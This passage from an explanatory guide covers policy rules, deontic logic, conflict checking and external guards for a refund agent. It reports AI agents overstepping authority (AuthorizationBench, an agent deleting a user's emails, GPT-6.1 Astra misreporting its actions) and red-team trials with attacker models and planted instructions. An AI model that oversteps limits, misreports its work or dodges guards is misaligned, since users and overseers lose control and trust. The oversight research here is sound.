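It is easy to create such a duty by accident. The shop's policy lets the agent send messages only to the customer in the conversation, so a report to staff would be a forbidden message. Before the shop can require reports, it has to permit them. (Two duties can also contradict each other, even if the agent could meet either one alone.)

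Ability includes having enough time and resources. The agent might be able to answer any single request within four hours, but not all thousand requests that arrive after a faulty batch of lamps. The four remedies that Jung and colleagues list for an agent that can achieve too little also apply to one with too many duties. The shop could raise a limit on how fast the agent can look up orders, permit it to send one notice about the fault to everyone affected, have staff take some requests, or extend the deadline.

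The right choice depends on the cause. If an agent misses deadlines because it doesn't understand the requests, wider permissions would be a poor remedy.

### Putting a price on violations

An agent that can't meet all its duties needs a way to decide which to miss. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* extends the policy language AOPL with penalties of one to three points. At each step of a possible plan, the software finds the rules that apply and adds points for each required action the plan omits and each forbidden action it includes. Rolling past a stop sign adds two points, for example, and exceeding the speed limit by 20 miles per hour or more adds three.

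In one example, a simulated car has to cross a town where a school bus has stopped on one of the roads. In non-emergency mode, the planner minimises penalties first and time second. It finds a route that takes 67 units of time, breaks no rules and includes a stop for the bus. In emergency mode, it minimises time first and finds a route that takes 30 units and incurs 15 penalty points. The car ignores a "Do not enter" sign and speeds on all four stretches of road.

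Neither mode balances time against penalties. In an emergency, the planner accepts any number of penalty points to save one unit of time, and in normal conditions it accepts any delay to avoid a single point. The paper suggests an alternative in which the planner finds the plan with the fewest points among those that meet a time limit. It also makes an exception for rules that protect people from harm. Breaking one carries a 50-point penalty, and a separate constraint excludes any plan that incurs it. In a later test, the car therefore stops for pedestrians even in an emergency, while an older planner that ignored penalties does not stop.

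That exception is a good reason not to handle every violation with a point penalty. If breaking a rule only loses points, the agent may break it whenever the benefit seems large enough, and an agent that misjudges the benefit will break it too often. Deducting points also doesn't compensate the person harmed. Choosing the numbers is difficult too, and the paper leaves that to experts in ethics and the relevant field. On a scale of one to three, ten minor lapses add up to more than three of the most serious ones, which may not be what the experts intended.

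Penalties are more useful for ranking duties that compete for the agent's time. The shop could set a penalty of one point for a late reply and two for a refusal without reasons, so that an overloaded agent would reply late rather than leave out its reasons. The agent's payment limits should be absolute, because no emergency would require it to exceed them.

### The refund agent's obligations

The shop adds these rules to its policy, including the permission that the agent needs to contact staff:

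```
OBLIGE answer
  trigger:    a customer asks for a refund
  act:        reply with a decision, or say that staff will decide
  deadline:   4 hours
  owed to:    the customer
  if missed:  the request goes to staff

OBLIGE explain refusal
  trigger:    the agent refuses a refund
  act:        send the customer the reason in writing
  deadline:   4 hours
  owed to:    the customer
  if missed:  the case goes to staff
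  waived if:  the telephone system shows that the customer
              is on a call with staff

OBLIGE state grounds
  trigger:    the agent asks to make a refund
  act:        fill in the delivery date and the clause that applies
  deadline:   before payment
  owed to:    head of finance
  if missed:  the payment does not go through

OBLIGE report
  trigger:    every 25th small refund
  act:        send staff the last 25, marking any doubtful ones
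  deadline:   1 hour
  owed to:    head of finance
  if missed:  small refunds stop until the report arrives

OBLIGE hand over
  trigger:    the order is under returns terms newer than the
              appraisal, or the customer writes in a language
              that the trial did not include
  act:        pass the conversation to staff
  deadline:   before any refund in that conversation
  owed to:    head of customer service
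  if missed:  any refund in that conversation needs staff approval

STANDARD small refunds
  measure:    100 small refunds a month, chosen at random
  judged by:  staff who have not seen the agent's answer
  limit:      at most 2 wrong
  owed to:    head of finance
  if missed:  every small refund needs staff approval until
              a new appraisal

PERMIT contact staff
  action:     send a case or a report to the staff queue
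  resource:   conversations and refunds that the agent has handled
  period:     1 Oct 2026 to 31 Mar 2027
```

Software can apply most of these consequences without the agent's cooperation, by withholding payments or moving cases to another queue, but several create work for staff. If the agent fails because too many customers have written at once, hundreds of missed requests could reach staff together. The shop should therefore check how many cases its staff could take over in a day before relying on them as the fallback.

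## Checking a policy for contradictions and impossible duties

The refund agent's policy now has twelve rules that together will eventually forbid the agent to do something it must do, and that leave some customers with no way to get a refund through the agent. These faults are easy to miss when reading one rule at a time, because each rule looks sensible alone. Logicians have studied clashes between duties and permissions since the 1950s, and software can find many of them before an agent starts work.

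### The logic of "ought" and "may"

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, starts from one symbol, O, meaning "it is obligatory that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) shows how permission (P) and prohibition (F) follow from it, where ¬ means "not":

- P*p* = ¬O¬*p*. An act is permitted if there is no duty to avoid it.
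- F*p* = O¬*p*. An act is forbidden if there is a duty to avoid it.

The system adds a few principles to ordinary logic. Under axiom K, O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*), if it is obligatory that *p* implies *q*, and *p* is obligatory, then *q* is obligatory too. Under axiom D, O*p* → ¬O¬*p*, nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, mostly for technical convenience. The system has no axiom O*p* → *p*, because people and agents sometimes break their duties.

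In this logic, an act is either permitted or forbidden. But a written policy may not mention an act at all, which is why the shop needed default deny. The policy language AOPL allows for such gaps by requiring separate rules to conclude that an act is "permitted", "not permitted" or "obliged".

### When several authorities write the rules

Axiom D is a reasonable demand on one careful author, but real policies often have several authors. Joshi and colleagues describe three rules that each make sense to the people who wrote them: an organisation prohibits exporting any dataset, a project lets its members export a particular one, and a regulatory override allows exports in response to a subpoena.

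Duties can clash in the same way. Suppose the shop's lawyers forbid the agent to write to anyone who threatens to sue, while customer service requires it to answer every refund request within four hours. If a customer asks for a refund and threatens to sue, both rules apply.

Standard deontic logic handles this badly, because two conflicting duties make everything obligatory. The formula *p* → (¬*p* → *q*) is a logical truth, since anything follows from a contradiction. Standard deontic logic makes every logical truth obligatory, and applying axiom K twice then gives O*p* → (O¬*p* → O*q*). So if the agent must both reply and not reply, it must also do anything else, including paying every customer $500. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this deontic explosion. Giving up axiom D doesn't prevent it, because the derivation doesn't use D.

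Software that applies a policy therefore needs some way to contain a conflict. The policy's authors also need to know which conflicts it contains.

### Five faults to look for

The shop's policy already contains the second, third and fourth faults in this table. The other two would appear if the shop added the rules described.

| Fault | Refund example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| An act both permitted and forbidden | The head of finance permits refunds of up to $50, and customer service then bans refunds on clearance goods. A customer returns a $20 clearance lamp. | State which rule prevails |
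| An act required but not permitted | The duty to answer customers has no end date, but the permission to send them messages ends on 31 March 2027. From 1 April, the agent must reply and may not. | Give both rules the same end date and renew them together |
| A duty beyond the agent's appraised competence | The agent must answer every refund request, even one in a language that its trial did not include. | Have it send a fixed sentence that a person has translated |
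| A case no rule covers | Both refund permissions require the money to go to the card that paid. Neither covers a customer who paid by bank transfer, even if staff approve the refund. | Permit approved refunds to the bank account that paid |
| A permission whose conditions can never hold | The agent may refund a delivery charge if staff have approved it and no member of staff has opened the case. | Remove one of the conditions |

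Under default deny, a missing or unusable permission only blocks work, but someone in a hurry may get around the block by granting a much broader permission.

Standard deontic logic can't express that a duty exceeds an agent's competence, because it has no symbol for ability. Philosophers often add the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, which makes a duty to do the impossible a contradiction. That principle is too weak here, because the agent can produce a reply in Portuguese, but nobody knows how often the reply would be wrong. A useful check would look up each required act's task class in the appraisals and flag any act that has no appraisal or whose upper bound on errors is too high. The shop's obligations don't name task classes yet, so someone would have to add them first.

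### Duties that arise from a breach

A principal that accepts some rate of error should also say what its agent must do after breaking a rule. Suppose the shop tells its agent, "Do not refund without a receipt; if you do, report it." The duty to report is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines as a duty that applies only if something wrong is the case. Duties to apologise, to pay a fine or to return money taken by mistake have the same form.

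These duties are surprisingly hard to put into logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a story about a man called Jones, which Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write as follows:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O*go*.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(*go* → *tell*).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬*go* → O¬*tell*.
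4. He doesn't go: ¬*go*.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply O*tell* by axiom K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours. Sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬*tell* by ordinary logic, so he ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both duties, yet the four sentences seem consistent in English.

The shop would have the same problem if it also told its agent not to send staff needless reports. It ought to be that the agent makes no refund without a receipt, and that if it makes no such refund, it sends no report. If the agent then made one, the logic would require it both to report the refund and not to report it.

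Writing the reporting duty in the form of sentence 2 removes the contradiction but gives the agent no guidance on what to do after a breach. The duty would become "it ought to be that if the agent refunds without a receipt, it reports the refund." As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sentence of this form already follows from the primary duty. Whenever the agent obeys the ban, "if it refunds without a receipt, it reports the refund" is true simply because the first part is false. For the same reason, the ban also implies that it ought to be that if the agent refunds without a receipt, it deletes the order record.

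Many rule languages avoid the paradox by deriving duties only from facts. In AOPL, for example, a rule attaches a duty to the current state of the world, and the language has no built-in counterpart of axiom K for deriving one duty from another. If the rules were "tell the neighbours if you are going" and "do not tell them if you are not going", only the second would apply to Jones, because he is not going. However, the software can't infer from Jones's duty to go that he ought to tell his neighbours, and that inference would be useful for planning ahead.

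*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) explains that logicians have also introduced a conditional operator, O(*A*/*B*), read as "*A* is obligatory if *B*". Others give each duty a time, so that the duty to report begins only after the bad refund. But timing doesn't solve cases where both duties can hold at the same moment. Gupta and colleagues mention a version in which there ought to be no dogs, and there ought to be a warning sign if and only if there are dogs.

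Gupta and colleagues propose a simpler method using answer set programming, in which software finds every set of conclusions that fits a group of rules. They treat a duty as a filter that excludes situations where someone hasn't met it, unless another rule establishes that the duty has been broken. For Jones, the filters leave two acceptable situations, one where he goes and says he's coming and one where he does neither. Once it is given that he isn't going, only the second remains.

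This works for Jones, but Gupta and colleagues use the same device for exceptions. In their example, diners must not eat with their fingers, except for asparagus, which they must eat that way. Someone who eats asparagus with their fingers breaks no rule, but an agent that refunds without a receipt does, even if it reports the refund. Software that treated the two cases alike could turn the shop's rule into "you may refund without a receipt, provided you report it". The shop should record each breach separately and set aside the ban only for that refund, so that the agent isn't excused for later ones.

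### Ways to settle a conflict

Suppose the shop has three rules about clearance goods. The head of finance permits refunds of up to $50 (rule A). Customer service forbids refunds on clearance goods (rule B). The head of finance then permits refunds of up to $50 on clearance goods that arrive broken (rule C). The shop wants the agent to refund a broken $20 clearance lamp but not one that the customer has simply stopped liking. The result depends on how the software settles conflicts:

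| Method | Broken lamp | Unwanted lamp | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last matching rule wins, in the order A, B, C | Refund | No refund | Moving A to the end would refund both |
| A prohibition always wins | No refund | No refund | A separate permission can't create an exception |
| The more specific rule wins | Refund | Undecided | Many pairs of rules overlap without either being narrower |
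| The higher authority wins, with finance above customer service | Refund | Refund | A senior person's general rule defeats a junior person's careful one |
| Explicit priorities, with C over B and B over A | Refund | No refund | Someone has to think of each conflicting pair |

Preferring the more specific rule doesn't work for the unwanted lamp, because rule A limits the amount and rule B limits the type of goods, so neither is a special case of the other. It works for the broken lamp because everything rule C covers is also clearance goods.

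Real engines use several of these methods. According to Joshi and colleagues, Cedar always lets a prohibition win, XACML lets each set of policies choose a method for combining its rules, and the Open Policy Agent relies on the order in which it loads bundles of rules. (Order doesn't always matter in the last of these. The shop's Rego permission has two alternatives, and either is enough wherever it stands.)

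AOPL uses explicit priorities to resolve conflicts between rules. In the driving example of *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, the rules against speeding override the permission to cross at a green light. Without that priority, one rule would permit a speeding car to cross at a green light and another would forbid it to cross at that speed.

For limits based on competence, letting prohibitions override permissions is probably the best default, for the same reason as default deny. If a forgotten exception blocks a refund, the customer will soon complain. The shop can still allow the refund by writing the exception into the ban, as in "no refunds on clearance goods unless they arrive broken". This works well while one team can edit all the rules, but it is awkward when somebody else owns the ban. No method of choosing between permissions and prohibitions helps when the agent has a duty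 to do something forbidden. If the lawyers' ban stops the agent from replying to a customer who threatens to sue, the customer's request still goes unanswered, so the ban should come with a duty to pass the case to staff.

### AgenticRei's data-export example

AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, uses explicit priorities to let one authority make an exception to another's rule. Their export policy, simplified, is:

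```
Prohibition X: actor AnyAgent; action Export;
               constraint IsRegulatedDataset
Permission Y:  actor AnyAgent; action Export;
               constraints IsRegulatedDataset, HasComplianceWaiver
Priority:      Y over X
```

An agent has a waiver if it presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy. Before the engine applies the rules, other software discards any credential from an issuer the policy doesn't trust. Four kinds of request are possible:

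| Request | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated dataset, no credential | X | Refused |
| Regulated dataset, credential from an untrusted issuer | X | Refused |
| Regulated dataset, credential from the compliance authority | X and Y | Allowed, because Y has priority |
| Unregulated dataset | None | Refused by default |

The last row is probably unintended. Taken alone, the policy lets an approved agent export regulated data but stops every agent from exporting harmless data. A real organisation would presumably have another policy that permits ordinary exports, but a check should report this kind of gap.

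Engines with flat lists of rules can reach the same four decisions, because under default deny permission Y is enough by itself, although Joshi and colleagues claim that such engines can't express this policy. If another policy contained a broader permission to export, a Cedar ban could include the waiver as an exception.

AgenticRei adds a separate, named record of which rule prevails. The compliance authority can create an exception without editing the organisation's ban, and a higher authority can control who may set such priorities. This is useful in a large organisation but more than the shop needs. The record covers only one pair of rules, so if a project added its own permission to export a dataset, someone would have to rank that permission against the ban as well.

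### Tools that check and explain a policy

Inclezan built a framework for static analysis of AOPL policies, which means examining them without running the agent. It finds the statements responsible when a policy is inconsistent, is ambiguous or doesn't cover an action in a given state. It also finds cases where the policy requires an unauthorised action.

The method depends on translating the policy and the state into an answer set program. Each answer set is one consistent set of conclusions, so the number of them is informative:

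- If there are none, the policy contradicts itself. One strict rule might permit a refund while another forbids it.
- If there are several, the policy is ambiguous. Two rules that hold "normally" might conflict with no priority between them, so one answer set permits the refund and another forbids it.
- If there is exactly one, the policy gives a definite set of conclusions, though it may still fail to mention the refund or may require something it also forbids.

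*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* calls the last of these problems a modality conflict. It arises in AOPL because permissions and obligations are separate, so the software can derive both obl(*e*) and ¬permitted(*e*) for the same action *e* without detecting a contradiction. A checker has to look for the pair. The paper's planner also assumes an unambiguous policy, so the policy has to be checked before planning.

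The results apply to one state at a time, so checking a policy thoroughly can take a lot of work. A policy that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, although a conflict between two rules usually depends on only a few of those facts.

AgentCap, which issues a token for each tool call, includes an analyser that checks which permissions an agent can hold together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight permissions. Six of the 28 possible pairs were prohibited, and the analyser found no way for an agent to combine access to sensitive data with a channel to the outside world. But the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer, because the prerequisites conflicted with a rule about which permissions could be held together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to correct a similar problem in their banking policy. The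 analyser then confirmed that an agent could obtain all the permissions needed for each of six legitimate jobs. Specialists made these mistakes in small policies, so a shop should expect to make them too.

More expressive languages don't necessarily come with better checks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei, the language behind AgenticRei, still lacks static analysis.

Explanations help people find faults that an automatic check misses. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* describes a program that answers "Why this rather than that?" questions about a hospital's nurse schedule. The program constructs an alternative without the action in question, then looks for rules that the alternative would break. If a nurse named Zelda prefers day shifts and someone asks why she has a day shift on Thursday, the program answers that any other shift would have gone against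 her preference, at a penalty of three points.

A shop might similarly explain a refused $40 refund by saying that the customer had already received $25 on the same order, and the total would have exceeded $50. To explain this later, the shop has to record the amounts as well as the name of the rule. AgenticRei's log identifies the matching rule and the policy version, but records only the names of the attributes it used, not their values.

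### Rules that are consistent and wrong

None of these tools can check whether a policy matches what its authors meant. If the head of finance had typed $500 instead of $50 as the limit for small refunds, the policy would have been just as consistent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that analysis can't make up for a policy that permits too much or relies on the wrong source of information.

AgenticRei's export policy may have a fault of this kind. As printed, the waiver condition checks who issued the credential but not which dataset it covers, so approval to export one regulated dataset would allow an agent to export all of them. That might be intended, but only someone who knows the waiver's purpose could tell.

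The shop can look for such faults by writing sample requests, having the head of finance decide each one without consulting the policy, and comparing those decisions with the policy's results. The samples should include amounts just above and below each limit, unusual payment methods, and dates after each permission expires.

One sample might be a $300 refund that staff have approved. The policy lets the agent pay it but not tell the customer it is coming, because the agent may promise only refunds small enough to make without approval. The shop forgot about approved refunds when it limited what the agent could promise. This creates no contradiction or impossible duty, but the shop should extend the agent's permission to reply so that it covers approved refunds.

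## Enforcing the policy outside the agent

The easiest way to enforce a policy is to state its limits in the agent's instructions and trust the agent to keep to them. Current agents usually do, but they overstep often enough that a principal shouldn't rely on instructions for any limit that matters.

### Whether agents keep to limits stated in words

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, AuthorizationBench, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 cases, from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers, in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. They turned each case into a task, then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for 286 tasks in all.

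Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that finds the right fix completes the task, but it oversteps if it also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum. A language model read the record of each run and judged completion and overstepping separately. A person rechecked 100 runs and agreed with the model about overstepping in 97.

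Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Model | Tasks completed | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
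|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 92.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both differences are larger than chance would readily explain.

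Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when given malicious instructions (17.6%). The comparison used 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks. One version had malicious instructions planted in material the agent would read, and the other had an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, a tempting item just outside the task, or an approved route that took more steps than a shortcut. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models to resist planted commands, whereas a shortcut looks like part of the job. Higher stakes didn't reliably restrain the agents. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

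Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks in their test around situations already known to lead agents to overstep, and ordinary work presumably contains fewer of these. However, the test counts only the actions on each task's list and limits runs to five minutes and 35 turns, so it would miss other kinds of overstepping and any that develop over days.

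The agents also had to infer their limits, because nothing they could read named the unauthorised action. An explicit ban might work better. In the trials of Redpanda's system, Millstone and colleagues compared agents given six explicit data-handling rules with agents given none. The rules mostly made agents less likely to disclose protected data they had already read. They cut the share of runs in which an exact protected value appeared in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7%. The share in which agents read protected data fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%, and the share in which they made forbidden changes fell from 8.1% to 5.5%.

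An explicit instruction can also get lost while the agent works. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages anyway. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. She had tried the agent on a small test inbox first, and called releasing it on the real one a "rookie mistake".

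The size of the real inbox seems to have caused the failure. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes it to context compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and Yue's instruction was apparently lost in the process. She had already deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists only a reported attempt to delete them.

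### What the test leaves open on purpose

AuthorizationBench has no access controls to block unauthorised actions. Zhang and colleagues left them out because being able to delete a file is different from having permission to delete it, and they wanted to see what agents do when they can take either authorised or unauthorised actions. They also made sure that an agent could always complete its task without exceeding its permissions.

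The 19.2% therefore describes agents restrained only by their instructions. It is most relevant to a principal who gives an agent a powerful credential and a written request to be careful, as Yue did. If something outside the agent checked each action, many of the same attempts would fail, and the figure would be closer to a measure of how much the check would have to block.

The check can only apply limits written into the policy, though, and many of the limits in AuthorizationBench come from the request itself. An agent asked to suggest which emails to delete has no authority to delete them, while one asked to clear out old promotions does. A standing rule that permits deletion would allow it in both cases. The principal can prevent this by granting only the permissions each task needs. An agent that only makes suggestions would get permission to read the inbox but not to delete emails,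 so it couldn't delete any even if it forgot its instructions.

The principal also cannot rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may help, or more careful agents may ask more. But in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

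### Skill at a task and respect for its limits

An agent that is good at a task can still overstep its limits. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations, most of which completed between 93% and 97% of the tasks, yet the rates of overstepping among these ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. They also found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping across all 24, but this is weaker evidence because most of the completion rates were so close together.

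An agent can even become less restrained as its skill improves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

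These articles draw on a Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so the size of the decline is unclear, but Jain's explanation is plausible. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up when work got hard, and found it difficult to combine that persistence with restraint. A model that has learned to push through obstacles may treat limits the same way.

The shop's 2.3% upper bound on wrong small refunds is therefore no evidence about whether the agent will exceed its permissions. The shop should add test cases in which the quickest way to settle a claim is to exceed them, and count those attempts separately from errors. It also shouldn't treat the agent's own report as evidence of what the agent did.

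### How a guard works

A guard is a component outside the agent that checks each action the agent attempts against the policy. It usually sits between the agent and its tools. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay a customer $30 for a broken lamp:

1. **Intercept the call.** The agent's payment request goes to the guard instead of the payment system.
2. **Identify the actor, action and resource.** Here they are the refund agent, making a refund, and the customer's order. The guard reads these from the structured call, so it doesn't have to interpret the agent's prose. It takes the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent, not from anything the agent writes.
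3. **Evaluate the rules.** The guard looks up the facts they depend on, such as earlier refunds to this customer, the number of small refunds since the last staff check, and the current appraisal.
4. **Allow or refuse.** If every condition holds, the guard passes the request to the payment system. Otherwise, it returns a refusal and no money moves.
5. **Log the decision.** The record includes the call, the facts used, the rule that applied, the version of the policy and the result.

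If any step fails, the guard refuses. AgenticRei, the prototype from Joshi and colleagues, refuses if there is an internal error, a timeout or a missing rule. If the shop's order database doesn't respond, the guard can't check whether an order has already reached its $50 limit, so it has to treat the limit as reached.

The drawback of this convention is that a broken guard stops every refund until somebody repairs it or staff take over. The convention also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is usually true of payments, but a robot that loses permission halfway across a road needs a safe way to finish crossing or go back, and the principal has to plan that in advance.

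The guard works only if every call goes through it. Millstone and colleagues point out that removing a tool from the list the agent sees isn't enough, because the tool may still work if the agent calls it. The shop should store the payment key where only the guard can use it. The guard also has to check and update the count of small refunds in a single operation, or two requests arriving together could both be approved as the hundredth.

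In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds to check each call, including any lookup of attached duties. The rule engine used less than one millisecond of that, and communication between the components took most of the rest. The engine works out the consequences of the rules when it loads them, so each decision is a quick lookup. A real deployment would be slower if the engine ran on another machine or had to verify signed credentials. Even so, a customer waiting several seconds for a language model to reply wouldn't notice the added delay.

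A guard also lets staff stop the agent without its cooperation. If they suspend its permissions, the guard blocks the next call, regardless of what the agent remembers. Yue had no such control within reach. Staff still have to use such a control promptly. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

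### Checking what comes back

In Redpanda's design, which Millstone and colleagues call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a guard checks each exchange between the agent and the business system twice. Before a request reaches the system, the guard can allow it, refuse it, hold it for an outside decision, or narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one team's records. Before the answer reaches the agent, the guard can drop whole records, remove fields and mask sensitive text. The agent can't leak data or follow malicious instructions that the guard has removed.

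The shop could use the second check on order records. The agent needs the item, price, dates and payment method to decide on a refund, but not the customer's home address or the staff's private notes, so the guard can remove those.

In the trials, adding the guard to the six written rules stopped all the forbidden changes, and no protected data reached the agents, although exact protected values still appeared in 0.2% of final answers. The overall failure rate fell almost to zero, but some scenarios had many more tasks than others. With scenarios weighted equally, the guard reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Failures were less frequent with the guard in 23 of the 34 scenarios and equally frequent in the other 11.

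The guard also reduced failures on 20 tasks in which another language model played an attacker and rephrased its requests after each reply. Agents with only written rules failed in 74.9% of the completed runs, compared with 0.9% for agents with the guard.

In further tests on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls only on requests and on which records came back left 46.7% of runs free of failures. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Also masking whole fields and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking sensitive patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. A guard that only allows or refuses calls would therefore not have prevented many of the failures, at least on tasks that Redpanda designed around protected data.

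Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second language model review the agent's messages, with no guard on its tools. That arrangement failed in 58.6% of runs and needed 930 extra model calls. The reviewer could withhold a bad answer, but only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

### What a guard cannot do

A guard can check an action but not its purpose. The agent makes the same call to refund $30 whether the customer's lamp broke or the customer is lying, so the guard allows both refunds if they meet the conditions. The four wrong small refunds in the shop's trial could all have been within the agent's permissions. A guard keeps the agent inside the bounds the shop has set, but the error rate inside those bounds still depends on the agent's competence.

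Some limits are also too vague for any guard to apply. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The agent sent the dates, along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the language model judging the run did not. Software can enforce either reading, but only after the principal has chosen one.

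Removing data doesn't stop an agent from inferring it either. In four of the 1,065 guarded runs in Redpanda's trials, the final answer contained an exact email address that the guard had kept from the agent. The agents had worked it out from information they were allowed to see.

A guard also can't make the agent carry out its duties. If the agent misunderstands a customer's question, blocking its answer won't produce a good one. A refusal can even make the agent break a promise, as when it promises a customer $40 and the guard then blocks the payment. The shop should have the agent check with the guard before it promises anything.

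What the agent learns from a refusal also matters. Redpanda's guard reports only that the call failed, because an explanation might reveal that protected data exists. AgenticRei returns a message saying that the call violated the policy. The shop has little need to keep its refund limits secret, so its guard should explain why it refused a call. An agent that knows it has reached the cap can pass the case to staff instead of trying again.

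Strict rules also stop legitimate work. Agents in Redpanda's trials fulfilled fewer requests with the guard than with the written rules alone. Some of that drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. On the 54 tasks where the guard was supposed to allow a narrower version of the request, agents with the guard had a fulfillment rate of 71.7%. Their rate was 90% on the five tasks that needed no change, but five tasks are too few to show how often a guard would interfere with ordinary work.

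Narrowing a request can cause mistakes that are harder to notice. An agent that receives a filtered list may treat it as complete and report the wrong total. The software that combines the agent's request with the policy's conditions can also fail. In 116 of Redpanda's main trials, the simulated business system mishandled the combined search because of a fault, and in 65 of those it returned more than it should have. Leaving out all 116 trials barely changes the results, but a guard that can't reliably combine a request with the policy's conditions should refuse the request.

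The shop can track this cost by having staff review a sample of refused refunds each month and count the ones that the customer was owed. Staff can still approve most of these, so a wrongly refused refund typically costs the shop $3 and makes the customer wait. If one rule causes most of the wrong refusals, the head of finance can decide whether it prevents enough losses to justify them.

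## Making the agent ask before it acts

A guard can hold an action until a person approves it, as the shop's guard does with large refunds. This works only if the right actions reach a person and that person reviews them carefully. Without a written rule, current agents are poor at choosing when to ask, and people who get many requests tend to approve nearly all of them, including dangerous ones.

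### Asking for permission and asking for facts

An agent may need to ask because it lacks permission or because it lacks a fact. If a user wants the final report archived and two files have that name, the agent needs to know which one, even if it has permission to move both. If it proposes to delete a file permanently, it may know every relevant fact and still need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents ask, treats requests for permission and requests for information as separate responses because they call for different fixes.

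At the shop, the two kinds of question also go to different people. The customer can say which of two lamps arrived broken, but only staff can approve a $300 refund. An agent that accepted a customer's "yes, go ahead" as permission would let customers approve their own refunds.

An agent that asks for permission and information in the same question is less likely to act when it gets a plain approval. Pochampally gave the same plain approval to 227 questions from agents. The agents acted after 117 of the 120 simple requests for permission, but after only 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, 65% of those that offered an alternative and 33% of those about timing. If the shop wants staff to approve refunds with one click, its agent should settle the facts with the customer before asking for approval.

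### Whether agents know when to ask

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models judged every scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs designed to differ in one feature: scope (whether the user requested the action), stakes, reversibility, or visibility to other people. Three computer science students labelled all the scenarios for comparison.

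A model could agree with the students often without responding to the features that matter. To show this, Pochampally looked through the scenarios and wrote a crude rule that chose a response by keywords, such as words that sound risky. The rule matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), whereas the models responded to 46% to 71% of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, was equally likely to act when the stakes were high and when they were low.

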